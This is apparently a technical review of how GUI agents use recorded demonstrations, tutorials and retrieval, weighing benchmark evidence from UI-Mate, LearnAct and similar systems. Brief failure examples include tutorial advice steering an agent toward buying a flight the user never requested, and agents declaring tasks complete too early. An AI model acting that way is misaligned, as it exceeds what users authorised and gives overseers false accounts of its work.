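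This subtask is easy to get wrong because Godot keeps a reusable template of the fox and the game level contains a copy. Both have a "Bullet Scene" setting, and they look almost the same on the screen. Without the demonstration, the agent in the report's case study chose the correct bullet file but attached it to the copy in the level, and the run failed the relevant check. With the demonstration, it opened the template and changed the setting there. The criterion alone might not have prevented the mistake, since the Inspector can show the right file in either place. The demonstration helped because it included opening the template first, a step that the instruction leaves out.

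Over five runs of this task with each setup, the demonstration reduced the average length from 638 steps to 379. The average score rose from 82.7% to 86.7%, about 0.6 of the 15 checks. The agent could already complete most of the task by trial and error, so the demonstration mainly shortened the run. One of the five guided runs passed only 11 checks, fewer than any unguided run.

### Stricter and looser ways to follow a recording

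Li and colleagues' agent has much less freedom than UI-Mate's. It turns a recording into a numbered list of instructions and carries them out one at a time. For each click, the open model UI-TARS-1.5 finds the target on the live screen, and GPT-4o writes the code that performs the click. GPT-4o then checks the result by comparing screenshots from before and after. To make the comparison easier, each instruction includes the expected effect, such as a "Bookmark added" box opening after the agent clicks the star icon.

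If the effect doesn't appear, a component called the backtracker takes over. It uses the current and earlier screens to plan a few actions to get back, such as closing a pop-up or pressing the browser's back button. The agent then retries the step, and after a few failed recoveries it gives up or asks a person for help. The separate verifier is a useful safeguard that UI-Mate's pointer lacks, but it is also a language model and sometimes misjudges a step, especially when a click changes the screen only slightly.

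Strict following limits a recording to one job. In a published example, the agent follows 21 instructions to bookmark the web pages of four researchers, each of whom is named in the instructions. The list would have to be edited to bookmark anyone else's page. The names also mean the agent doesn't have to work out which people to choose, whereas *UI-Mate* reports that its demonstrations leave out task-specific answers such as data values.

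Li and colleagues tested their agent on 20 OSWorld tasks, drawn at random from the 130 that three leading open-source agents had all failed as of May 2025. With a human demonstration of each task, the agent completed 12 of the 20, or 60%. It completed 9 without the backtracker and 8 with neither the backtracker nor the verifier, so following the instructions alone accounted for most of the successes. The versions differed by only a few tasks, which could be due to chance.

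That 60% doesn't establish a 60-point gain from demonstrations, because the paper has no result for its own agent without the instructions. The agent might have completed some of the 20 tasks without them, given how much scores vary between runs. The three comparison agents scored 0% because only tasks they had failed were selected, and they used different models and software.

ShowUI-Aloha is closer to UI-Mate. Its planner, also GPT-4o, uses the written trace as a reference and chooses each step based on the live screen and its own earlier steps. A separate OpenAI tool performs the clicks and typing. Zhang and colleagues recreated 361 OSWorld tasks on Windows and Mac computers, and their agent completed 217 of them (60.1%), with one attempt per task and at most 50 steps per attempt. It completed 91.3% of the Chrome tasks but 37.6% of those that involved several applications.

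The demonstrations in that test showed slightly different tasks, because the testers changed file names and other details to keep the agent from simply repeating the demonstrated steps. In one case the agent had to copy every file with a certain ending while keeping the folder structure, but the demonstration showed someone copying a single picture between folders. That is arguably an easier task, so the agent had to work out part of the procedure itself.

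A comparison on 30 of the tasks is more useful than the overall score because it keeps everything in the system fixed except the trace. The agent completed 63.3% of these tasks with the trace and 36.7% without it, a difference of eight tasks. The team did not train any model for this comparison. The standard error of the difference is about 12 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. When the planner had the trace but no memory of its earlier steps, the agent completed 50.0%, so a good part of the benefit depended on the planner knowing how far it had got.

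The demonstrations helped much less with finding things on the screen. The agent failed most often because it selected the wrong element, particularly in GIMP and LibreOffice Impress, whose toolbars contain many similar icons. It also often selected too much or too little text when dragging the mouse. Li and colleagues found that their grounding model missed targets in many failed tasks, even with detailed written cues.

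The two systems' scores of about 60% aren't comparable, because one test used tasks that other agents had failed and the other used nearly the whole benchmark. Neither paper compares strict and flexible following with the same model and tasks, so the results don't show which works better. Strict following seems safer when every run should be identical, such as when submitting the same form each week, while flexible following makes more sense if the data or layout will change.

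### UI-Mate's results with same-task demonstrations

*UI-Mate* has the most detailed results. It reports three paired tests in which the agent attempts the same task that the demonstration shows. Each run could take up to 1,000 steps, with or without the demonstration. GameDev consists of eight tasks in Godot, one in Obsidian (a note-taking program) and one in QGIS (a mapping program).

| Test and model | Tasks × runs | Measure | Without (%) | With (%) | Average steps, without → with |
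|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld subset, UI-Mate-27B | 30 × 5 | Average task score | 40.27 | 65.75 | 33.3 → 30.0 |
| OSWorkerBench subset, UI-Mate-27B | 33 × 3 | Progress | 67.85 | 81.14 | 173.3 → 216.0 |
| OSWorkerBench subset, UI-Mate-27B | 33 × 3 | Task success | 17.17 | 35.35 | (same runs) |
| GameDev, UI-Mate-27B | 10 × 5 | Progress | 76.76 | 81.15 | 303.6 → 253.1 |
| GameDev, Kimi K2.6 | 10 × 5 | Progress | 83.46 | 88.46 | 226.2 → 257.5 |

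The first two tests show a real benefit. On the OSWorld subset, the gain was 25.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 42 based on variation between tasks. On the OSWorkerBench subset, progress rose by 13.3 points, with an interval of about 7 to 20, and the number of fully successful runs rose from 17 to 35 out of 99. The GameDev result is less convincing. UI-Mate-27B gained 4.4 points on average, but with only ten tasks the interval runs from about −2 to +10. The model already scored 100% on three tasks without help, improved on four and did slightly worse on three.

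The OSWorld results are very uneven. With the demonstration, 18 of the 30 tasks improved, eight stayed the same and four got worse. Four tasks went from failure in all five runs to success in all five, and these account for more than half of the average gain. In one of them, a Chrome task, the agent averaged 87 steps without ever succeeding, but with the demonstration it succeeded every time in about 22 steps. It had probably needed a specific menu or setting that it could not find by searching. Four other tasks stayed at 0% even with the demonstration, so knowing the procedure was not enough to complete them.

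On OSWorkerBench, demonstrations helped the agent finish tasks by serving as a checklist. One task requires it to sort six emails from potential customers, then update the customer database, create calendar events and post messages for each promising lead. Without a demonstration, the agent sorted all six correctly but fully processed only one of the two best leads before declaring the task complete. The demonstration showed the same series of actions repeated for each qualifying lead, without specifying which leads to process, and the agent's average score rose from 53% to 98%.

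A demonstration can also show a better way to check information. In a visa application adapted from OSWorld 2.0, the agent had to read several PDF documents and fill in a form. Without the demonstration, it enlarged the page but didn't scroll to the relevant fields, misread them, and attached a financial certificate for $12,000 when the application needed $18,000. The demonstration included maximising the PDF viewer and cross-checking the values. With it, the agent found the right certificate, and its score rose from 24.5% to 99.5%. The team chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such gains occur.

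### Selected tasks and edited recordings

The team chose the 30 OSWorld tasks from its agent's past failures, so the gain would be smaller on ordinary work. The agent still completed six of the 30 in all five new runs without a demonstration.

By a rough calculation, the gain across the 30 tasks is equivalent to completing 7.6 more tasks. If demonstrations changed nothing on the other 331 tasks in OSWorld, the score on the whole benchmark would rise by only 2.1 points. If they lowered the average score on those 331 tasks by 2.3 points, the gain would disappear. *UI-Mate* doesn't test whether this happens, but some loss is plausible. On the six tasks that the agent always completed unaided, its average fell to 80% with demonstrations, almost entirely because of one task. These results support using a demonstration where an agent is known to struggle, but they don't support attaching one to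 every task.

The 33 OSWorkerBench tasks are also difficult. Each involves three to five applications, and many require the agent to repeat a procedure or choose between branches, which is where a checklist should help most. UI-Mate-27B completed 41.0% of the full benchmark without demonstrations, under a tighter step limit, but only 17.2% of this subset.

The recordings also went through a good deal of preparation. In the general procedure that *UI-Mate* describes, a capable agent makes the first recording, then human annotators complete any parts the agent couldn't do, remove detours and repeated attempts, and keep the key actions. The report describes the OSWorld and OSWorkerBench demonstrations only as successful runs by a stronger agent, so it is unclear how much editing each one needed. Either way, an office worker who records a task between phone calls will produce something messier.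 The report has no test with unedited recordings, so a builder should allow time for someone to check each workflow.

In GameDev, the guided runs included relevant online tutorials as well as human recordings, while the unguided runs had neither. The 4.4-point gain is therefore the combined effect of both, and the recordings alone may have contributed less. The tutorials might also explain part of the gain for Kimi K2.6 on the same tasks.

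### Does it work without special training?

The published results don't show how much of UI-Mate-27B's gain depended on its training in using demonstrations, because *UI-Mate* doesn't test the base model, Qwen3.6-27B, with demonstrations. The nearest substitute is Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter general-purpose model from Moonshot AI, which received the same demonstrations in its own input format.

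With a demonstration, Kimi K2.6 improved by 5.0 points on GameDev, slightly more than UI-Mate-27B, and did better on six of the seven tasks that it hadn't already mastered. This is only weak evidence that special training is unnecessary, because the 95% interval for the gain is about −3 to +13 points and 3 of the 5 points come from the QGIS task. Kimi averaged 70% on that task without the demonstration and scored 100% in all five runs with it. On the other nine tasks, the average gain was 2.2 points.

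*UI-Mate* reports guided results for Kimi only on GameDev, where UI-Mate-27B gained least, so it's unknown whether Kimi would match UI-Mate-27B's much larger gains on the other two tests. Even on GameDev, the two models' scores aren't exactly comparable. On one Godot task, Kimi's scores are all multiples of 1/19 and UI-Mate-27B's are multiples of 1/18, so the checkers must have had different numbers of checks. Each model's guided runs can still be compared fairly with its own unguided runs.

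It is also uncertain whether Kimi K2.6 lacked such training. Kimi's announcement of the model doesn't mention training with GUI demonstrations, and NVIDIA's model card lists its training data as undisclosed. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on the previous version, states that supervised fine-tuning used only text, because adding human-designed visual examples at that stage made the model generalise less well. That makes extensive training on recorded demonstrations less likely, but K2.6 may have been trained differently, and later stages of training could have included them. The K2.6 announcement also advertises an ability to turn documents into reusable "skills", which suggests some practice in following supplied material.

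Kimi K2.6 is therefore best described as having no known training in following GUI demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also found a gain, and a larger one, in their 30-task comparison, which used GPT-4o without further training. Together, the two results make it likely that a strong general model can benefit from a well-prepared recording without being tuned for it, but they are too imprecise to show how much the tuning adds.

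### When a demonstration does harm

A demonstration did the clearest harm on a multi-application OSWorld task. UI-Mate-27B completed the task in all five runs without a demonstration and in none of the five with one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The agent took about 51 steps with the demonstration and 45 without, so it did not get stuck or stop at once. It probably made the same mistake each time, such as copying a detail that didn't fit or leaving a file in a state that the checker rejected. *UI-Mate* explains its losses only in general terms, saying that the agent may misapply a procedure or follow one that conflicts with the current screen.

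The other three OSWorld tasks that got worse are weaker evidence. Out of five runs each, successes fell from two to none, two to one, and five to four. Changes that small often happen between two sets of runs with the same setup.

Four of the 33 OSWorkerBench tasks had lower progress scores with demonstrations. The largest drop was from 53% to 18%, on a task whose average run grew from 224 steps to 313. Another task was the only one with a perfect score in every unguided run. With the demonstration, its score fell to 82% and its runs shortened from 122 steps to 89. A checklist could cause this if it omits something the task requires, because the agent has less reason to keep working once it has ticked off every item. The pointer could have a similar effect if the agent reports a subtask complete too soon. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

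A demonstration can also make a capable agent slower. Without guidance, Kimi K2.6 often typed commands in a terminal to avoid long sequences of clicks, while the recordings mostly showed work done through menus and buttons. On the Obsidian task, its average run grew from 193 steps to 463 with the demonstration, and its score rose by less than one point. The recording shows one way that works, which may be a poor choice for an agent that knows a faster one. The slowdown matters less if the user needs the work done in a particular way.

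Most of these losses would be easy to miss in an average. To find the serious ones, a builder can run each important task several times both with and without the recording, then remove any recording that makes the results worse. Five runs each way would have been enough to reveal the OSWorld task that went from complete success to complete failure.

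## Finding the right past demonstration

In most tests so far, someone had already paired each task with a suitable recording. A company with hundreds of recordings needs software to do the pairing, because the recordings won't all fit in the model's input and an unsuitable one can make the agent perform worse. This search is called retrieval. Most systems search by the wording of the instructions, which is fast but doesn't use the steps in each recording.

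### Ranking recordings by their instructions

LearnAct, the phone agent by Liu and colleagues, is a typical example. When a person's recording enters the store, Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each action in words such as "On Search Page, click the search box, to enter keywords", much as in UI-Mate. The model also notes any fact on the screen that later steps will need, such as a price. The store keeps the instruction, the descriptions and the raw actions with their pixel coordinates, but not the screenshots.

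A small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 then turns each stored instruction into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the same model embeds its instruction, and the system compares the new embedding *q* with each stored embedding *d* by their cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

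The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The system puts the one to three highest-ranked demonstrations in the prompt, each written as an instruction followed by a numbered list of actions and descriptions. It searches once, before the first action, and keeps them in full in the prompt at every turn.

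The 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues also requires demonstrations to reach a minimum similarity, but gives no value for it. The version published in July 2026 takes the highest-ranked demonstrations with no minimum, so the agent always receives a demonstration, even if the store holds nothing relevant.

This example uses invented instructions and embeddings, and each embedding has three numbers instead of 384. A user asks the agent to "cancel the team meeting next Tuesday". The meeting repeats every two weeks, and later meetings should stay in the calendar. The embedding of the new instruction is (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3.

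| Stored instruction | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the team lunch on Tuesday | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 |
| Set up a team meeting every second Tuesday | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 |
| Move this Friday's budget review to 3 pm, but not the later ones | (6, −2, 3) | 0.52 |
| Export last month's expenses | (2, −3, 6) | 0.19 |

For the team lunch, the calculation is (2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2) / (3×7) = 20/21, or 0.95. With a threshold of 0.6, the lunch and the meeting set-up qualify, and a system that uses one demonstration picks the lunch.

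### Similar wording, different procedure

The lunch recording is the wrong one to use. The lunch was a single event, so the recording only shows someone opening the event and deleting it. To delete a repeating meeting, the agent must also choose whether to remove one meeting or the whole series, and the wrong choice would delete every later meeting. The budget review recording includes this step, because moving one meeting in a series brings up the same choice. But it ranks third and falls below the threshold because its instruction is about moving a review on a Friday.

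Searching past demonstrations by their recorded steps instead of their instructions is difficult because the agent doesn't yet know which steps its new task needs. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out this limit in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*.

A similar mismatch had a better outcome in *EchoTrail-GUI* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a phone agent that retrieves earlier successful runs. The agent had to delete duplicate expenses while keeping one copy of each. According to the paper's supplement, the search returned two runs, with similarities of 0.68 and 0.63, that each showed the deletion of a single named expense. Neither run involved looking for duplicates, but both showed where the expense list was, and the agent then found two identical "Public Transit" entries and deleted one. Without the runs, it deleted a flight ticket that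 had no duplicate and declared the task complete. A partial match can therefore be useful if the agent works out the missing part itself.

*DeltaReplay* (2026) makes this judgement for each step. If a stored step still applies, the agent carries it out. If it applies only in part, for example because it contains a name from the old task, the agent uses it as a guide to choose a new action. Otherwise, the agent ignores it. *EchoPath* (2026) also checks whether the stored actions can be matched to the current screen, and returns to ordinary operation if they can't.

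The search can also take the current screen into account. *SE-GA* (2026) scores each stored run by a weighted average of how similar its instruction is to the new one and how similar the run is to the current screen. In the calendar example, this kind of search could find the budget review recording once the question about the series appeared. *Universal Retrieval for Multimodal Trajectory Modeling* (2025) trains a model specifically to search GUI recordings by text and images, and reports that it finds the right recording more often than strong general-purpose alternatives. That result doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete.

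### One demonstration or several

Liu and colleagues built the LearnGUI benchmark to test LearnAct. It has 2,252 offline tasks, scored by step accuracy, and 101 online tasks in live apps, scored by task success. The offline tasks come from AMEX, an existing collection of 2,946 phone recordings. The team used 2,001 of the offline tasks, from 44 apps, for training and the other 251, from nine different apps, for testing.

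In LearnGUI, all the demonstrations for an offline task come from the same app as the task, so the search never has to find the right app. The team also kept only tasks whose demonstrations had an average similarity above 0.6. LearnGUI therefore measures how much retrieval helps when the store contains a relevant demonstration, and a company's store often won't contain one.

The 2025 preprint tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and two small models that the team had fine-tuned on LearnGUI's training tasks. The 2026 version adds two Gemini 2.5 models, which are also well behind the current ones, and a comparison with randomly chosen demonstrations:

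| Step accuracy (%) | None | One random | One retrieved | Two retrieved | Three retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3 | 41.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5 | 49.8 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, tuned on LearnGUI | 71.8 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B, tuned on LearnGUI | 77.5 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 81.9 | 82.1 |

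Most of the benefit comes from the first demonstration. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it accounts for 19.0 of the 20.4 points gained with three, and UI-TARS-7B did slightly better with one than with two or three. One reason may be that later demonstrations are less relevant, since average similarity to the task falls from 0.80 with one demonstration to 0.75 with three. More demonstrations can also reduce accuracy in a particular app. In the music app, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 60.0% with one to 54.6% with three.

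Relevance matters more than quantity. For all five models, one retrieved demonstration gave a higher accuracy than three random ones.

### What the random demonstrations taught

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of LearnAct to see how much each contributed to Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy:

| What the prompt contained | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 19.3 |
| Retrieved demonstration, raw actions only | 40.6 |
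| Random demonstration, with descriptions | 41.6 |
| Retrieved demonstration, with descriptions | 51.7 |

The large gain from a random demonstration may come partly from knowledge of the app, not just from learning how to write an action. According to the 2026 version, the random demonstrations came from the same app as the task, so they could also show where the search box was or how to get from the home page to the settings.

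The action format alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the prompt without demonstrations already listed the allowed actions, gave examples of each and stated the screen size in pixels. Coordinates are a more plausible explanation, since the model mostly improved at details such as where to click. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro without a demonstration chose the right type of action, such as a click or a swipe, 64–68% of the time across four groups of tasks, but got the whole action right only 15–22% of the time. One retrieved demonstration raised the first figure by 9–14 points and the second by 29–36 points.

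The results with raw actions also support this. These actions are entries such as "CLICK[529,1751]", with no screenshot or description of what is at that point. Yet adding them along with the old instruction raised accuracy by 21.3 points. The model can't have learned much about the procedure from them, but an app's main buttons often stay in the same place, so it could copy their positions. It may also have learned which coordinate scale to use. Google's documentation for Gemini describes positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a model that answered on that scale would miss many targets on a phone screen measured in pixels.

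Coordinates can't explain the whole effect, however. The two tuned models had already practised writing pixel coordinates on 2,001 tasks, yet a random demonstration still raised their accuracy by 2.3 and 2.6 points. Replacing it with a retrieved one added another 3.2 and 2.7 points. Relevance therefore accounted for at least half of the gain for these models, compared with 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 40% for the Gemini 2.5 models. Training may have already taught the tuned models the basics, so they mainly needed to learn about the particular app and task.

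Random examples can also help a lot when there is no screen. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated email, shopping and payment apps by writing code that calls their programming interfaces (APIs). On 168 tasks, the agent completed 35.1% without an example, 58.9% with a random one and 64.0% with the most similar one. The random example therefore gave 82% of the gain from the most similar one, presumably by showing how to log in, look up an API and finish a task. Relevance had a larger effect on consistency. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all of several runs rose from 22.0% without an example to 43.5% with a random one and 57.1% with the most similar one.

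A demonstration from a different phone app would distinguish between these explanations, because it would show the notation and the scale but not the layout of the app under test. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test. Without one, the 32-point gain is poor evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned procedures from demonstrations. The 10.1 points that retrieval added over a random demonstration are better evidence, though some of that gain may come from copying coordinates from a more similar task.

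### Results in live apps

The online tasks use 101 of AndroidWorld's task templates. The team left out 15 that people found difficult, and recorded a person completing an example of each of the others. The agent received one retrieved demonstration per task:

| Task success (%) | Without | With one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, tuned on LearnGUI | 9.9 | 21.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B, tuned on LearnGUI | 18.1 | 32.8 |
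| Qwen3-VL-8B, not tuned | 47.6 | 56.9 |

The 2025 preprint had results on this test only for the two tuned models, not for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it couldn't show whether demonstrations help an untuned model finish tasks. In 2026 the team added Qwen3-VL-8B with its original weights. It gained 9.3 points, but that is only about nine tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +23 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The gains for the tuned models are more certain, although the interval for UI-TARS-7B still runs from about 3 to 27 points.

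UI-TARS-7B also started from an unusually low score. *Retrieval-augmented GUI Agents with Generative Guidelines* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 33.0% on AndroidWorld without demonstrations, almost the same as the 32.8% it reached here with them. The two tests may have used different prompts, action sets or model versions, or the tuning on LearnGUI may have made the model worse at AndroidWorld. In any of these cases, the demonstration may have partly compensated for a weak set-up.

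Finding a relevant demonstration was easy in this test. In all three published examples, the retrieved demonstration and the new task came from the same template and differed only in details. In one, the demonstration showed how to look up the amount of almond flour in a taco recipe, and the new task was to find the amount of buckwheat groats. The attempts with and without a demonstration also used different values in these examples, so they weren't exact pairs.

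With UI-TARS-7B, the retrieved demonstration added only 594 tokens (9.6%) and about 0.2 seconds to each step. A large model isn't essential for writing the descriptions. UI-TARS-7B completed 34.2% of tasks when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL wrote the descriptions and 32.8% when Gemini 1.5 Pro did, a difference too small to mean anything. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that involved complex screens, exact copying of text or several apps.

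### Letting an agent build the store

Agents can make the recordings themselves. In *EchoTrail-GUI*, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash explores each app. It first tries buttons it hasn't pressed, then sets itself a goal, such as adding an event, and pursues it. A second model scores each run from 1 to 5 for completion and efficiency, and runs that score at least 4 go into the store. Prompted separately, a model infers what task each run accomplished, and that description becomes the run's searchable instruction. The store has 4,143 runs from 25 apps, averaging 4.8 steps each.

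The search combines embedding similarity with BM25, a standard formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Matching exact words matters when a task names a particular app or menu, because an embedding may not distinguish it from similar ones. The agent receives the top two runs, since its success rate eventually fell as more were added.

With this store, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 35.0% to 46.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.5% to 51.7%. GPT-4o's gain may be overstated, because the same table lists it at 40.5% with M3A, an agent from AndroidWorld's developers, and *EchoTrail-GUI* uses AndroidWorld's prompts. Measured against that score, the gain is 11.2 points.

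Filtering out poor runs made a big difference. In a separate set of tests on AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 34.1% without stored runs, 46.6% with a filtered store and 31.0% with an unfiltered one. Li, Zhai and colleagues conclude that bad examples are worse than none, but they base this on a 3.1-point difference, which is fewer than four tasks. The evidence that filtering helps is much stronger, since the filtered store scored 15.6 points higher than the unfiltered one, or about 18 tasks. This also supports checking office recordings before adding them to a store.

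No one fine-tuned a model for this system, but its exploring agent had practised in AndroidWorld's apps before the test, so the system wasn't facing new apps. Two older models also use the store of what Gemini 2.5 Flash discovered. To explore a company's expenses tool this way, an agent would need a copy of the tool without real records, and it still couldn't discover the company's own conventions.

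### Using tutorials from the web

Xu and colleagues avoid recording demonstrations by searching about 2.6 million web tutorials. They extracted these from two large collections of web pages and added articles from WikiHow. Including the best-matching raw tutorials in full in the prompt raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AndroidWorld only from 22.0% to 22.4%. The pages are long, often cover a different version of the task, and contain a lot of irrelevant text.

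The team therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model, RAG-GUI, to read each tutorial before the agent does. At every step, RAG-GUI receives the task, the current state and the actions so far. It marks the tutorial as relevant or irrelevant and, if relevant, writes short advice for that point in the task. RAG-GUI first learned to imitate advice from GPT-4.1-mini. It then wrote several pieces of advice for steps whose correct action was known. The team trained it further on the advice that led the agent to choose the correct action.

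| Task success on AndroidWorld (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorials | 22.0 | 35.0 |
| Tutorials in full | 22.4 | 37.5 |
| Advice from an untrained Qwen model | 27.5 | 37.9 |
| Advice from RAG-GUI | 35.3 | 45.7 |

Training the adviser mattered more than having the tutorials, accounting for 7.8 of the 13.3 points gained by the 7B agent and 7.8 of the 10.7 gained by the 72B agent. Because RAG-GUI was trained on phone and web recordings, some of its advice may come from that training and not from the tutorial. Testing RAG-GUI without a tutorial would settle this, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a test. Either way, the system depends on fine-tuning the adviser, though not the acting model.

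Even the trained model can follow a tutorial too far. In the paper's main example, the user wants to search for a flight from Rotterdam to Puerto Natales, and the retrieved tutorial explains how to book one on another travel site. The wording is again similar, but the user's task ends at the search. RAG-GUI correctly fills in the cities and the date, but its advice then continues through passenger details and payment to confirming the trip. An agent that followed it to the end could buy a ticket the user didn't ask for.

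Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45.7% with tutorials and 46.6% with the runs in *EchoTrail-GUI*, a difference of about one task. Tutorials and runs seem about equally useful for popular phone apps, although the surrounding software differed. The web has no tutorials for an in-house tool, so the builder has to use human recordings or safe exploration.

### Whole runs or short snippets

A whole recording can include many steps that don't matter to the new task. Gupta and colleagues tried retrieving much smaller pieces at every step of an AppWorld task. Their agent writes a short thought before each action, such as "I need to find Stacy's user ID". The system searches the stored runs for similar thoughts and discards any with a score below 0.85. It then shows the agent up to two snippets, each with the matching step and the one after it. The snippets go at the end of the prompt, where they tend to get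 more of the model's attention, and disappear after one turn.

Snippets generally helped and cost very little, but they helped less than whole runs, and adding them to the best selection of whole runs did not improve results. With two whole runs as examples, GPT-4o completed 65.8% of the ordinary test tasks with or without snippets. On a harder set with unfamiliar apps, adding snippets changed its success rate from 38.7% to 38.2%.

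The system chose those two examples as a pair to cover as much of the new task as possible, which avoids picking two that are nearly identical. In the calendar case, a good pair would be one recording that cancels an event and one that changes a single meeting in a series. But the measured benefit was only one or two tasks, as choosing the two examples separately by the same similarity measure gave 64.9%.

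*Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026) argues for storing groups of actions that together achieve one part of a task, because a single tap reveals little about progress and a whole run is too coarse. Gupta and colleagues tried something similar. They had a model divide each task into subtasks, then retrieved examples for each one. That agent did worse than the one that used whole runs, probably because it had to plan all the subtasks before seeing the apps. A GUI agent that divided the task as it went might avoid this problem.

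The main argument for snippets is that they use fewer tokens, and its strength depends on how long the demonstrations are. In AppWorld, each additional whole run added around 100,000 tokens per task. LearnAct's written demonstrations add only about 8,300 tokens over a 14-step task, so replacing them with snippets would save little. Snippets would save more with a long demonstration such as UI-Mate's 323-action Godot recording, but UI-Mate already gets much of that saving by showing the detailed steps for only the current subtask.

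## Whether a demonstration helps with a different task or application

Even a good search often finds no recording of the exact task, so the agent has to work from a recording of something similar. How much that helps depends on which parts of the recording still apply to the new task.

Suppose the store has one calendar recording, of someone setting up a fortnightly team meeting, and a user wants to schedule a monthly budget review. The steps come in the same order: create an event, type the title, set the repeat rule and save. The repeat options are still under "Does not repeat", and the finished form should still show the rule next to the date. If the office now uses a different calendar program, the options may have another name, but event forms usually contain them, so the recording at least suggests where to look first.

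Other parts of the recording don't apply to the new task. The meeting title and date belong to the old task, and buttons may be in other positions, especially in another program. If the user wants reviews for four teams, a recording of one meeting doesn't show that the agent must repeat the procedure four times. A monthly review may also need an option such as "last Friday of the month", which the person in the recording never opened.

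UI-Mate's workflows already leave out positions and task-specific answers. Repetitions and missing controls are harder to handle, because the agent has to detect that the recording doesn't cover them.

### Other tasks in the same application

Liu and colleagues grouped the results on LearnGUI, their phone benchmark, by how similar the demonstration was to the new task. They measured screen similarity and action similarity separately.

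To compare the screens, they merged the structured lists of on-screen elements from every step of a task into one document. They weighted each term by TF-IDF, which is higher for terms that are frequent in that document and rare in the others, and computed the cosine similarity between the two tasks' weights. Two tasks score high if they pass through the same screens, in any order. To compare the actions, they had a model describe each step in words, as in LearnAct, and compared embeddings of the descriptions.

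A pair's screens counted as highly similar if their similarity score was above 0.9447, and its actions if theirs was above 0.9015. In the paper's example of a smart-home app, dimming two lights in the same room involves similar screens and actions, while scheduling the lights and scheduling the thermostat involve similar actions on different screens.

With one demonstration, step accuracy rose in all four groups:

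| Screen similarity | Action similarity | Test tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | UI-TARS-7B, tuned on LearnGUI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 37 | 14.6 → 50.2 (+35.6) | 71.2 → 77.8 (+6.6) |
| High | Low | 49 | 14.6 → 47.8 (+33.2) | 68.9 → 75.3 (+6.4) |
| Low | High | 56 | 21.8 → 52.3 (+30.5) | 74.2 → 80.1 (+5.9) |
| Low | Low | 109 | 14.9 → 44.2 (+29.3) | 72.2 → 75.0 (+2.8) |

Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 82% of its gain when the demonstration was least similar, which fits its large gain from random demonstrations.

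UI-TARS-7B had already been trained on LearnGUI's training tasks, so its results are more informative about procedures. It gained about 6 points from demonstrations with similar screens or similar actions, and less than half that when neither was similar. This is plausible, since a demonstration can show where things are or what to do with them. But the groups are small, and the 3.8-point difference between the top and bottom rows has a standard error of about 3 points, by a rough calculation that treats steps as independent.

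All demonstrations in LearnGUI, including those in the bottom row, came from the same app as the task, because the team expected people to record apps they use often. "Low" similarity is also relative, since the average test pair scored 0.87 on both measures. The table therefore shows that a demonstration can help with other tasks in the same app, but it gives no evidence about a new app.

Two larger gains in the same breakdown are misleading. With three demonstrations, UI-TARS-7B appears to gain 13.9 points when both similarities are high. That group has only 10 tasks, and its accuracy with demonstrations was 78.2%, close to the one-demonstration group's 77.8%. The gain is larger because the model scored lower on these 10 tasks without demonstrations.

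In the most similar group, Qwen2-VL-7B chose the right type of action 86.0% of the time with one demonstration and 85.0% with two. The paper lists gains of about 67 points with two demonstrations and suggests that a second example may trigger a sudden improvement, but it measures those gains from a starting score of 17.6%, compared with 80.7% for one demonstration. The difference between the starting scores is probably due to an error in the baseline.

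### Three records shown, five required

*UI-Mate* includes demonstrations made to test transfer on long office tasks. It pairs each of 45 OSWorkerBench tasks with a human recording of a related task that has the same general workflow but different names, values, starting states and details. Without guidance, Kimi K2.6 takes more than 100 turns on average to attempt one of these OSWorkerBench tasks.

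The report describes only a pilot on ten of the 45 tasks and gives no scores. The demonstrations helped on balance once the team repeated the relevant part of each workflow to match the number of items in the new task, but performance was still too unstable for a benchmark result.

An invented example shows why the number matters. A person records the processing of three sales leads, adding each one to the customer database and creating a follow-up event. They then post a summary to the team. The workflow has five subtasks:

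1. Open the list of leads.
2. Process the first lead.
3. Process the second lead.
4. Process the third lead.
5. Post the summary.

The new task has five leads, but the checklist moves to the summary after the third. Suppose the checker gives 2 points for each lead and 2 for a complete summary. An agent that follows the checklist earns 6 of 12 points, because its summary is incomplete. Its progress score is 50% and its task success is 0. A capable agent might notice the remaining leads on the screen, but the workflow may lead it to skip them.

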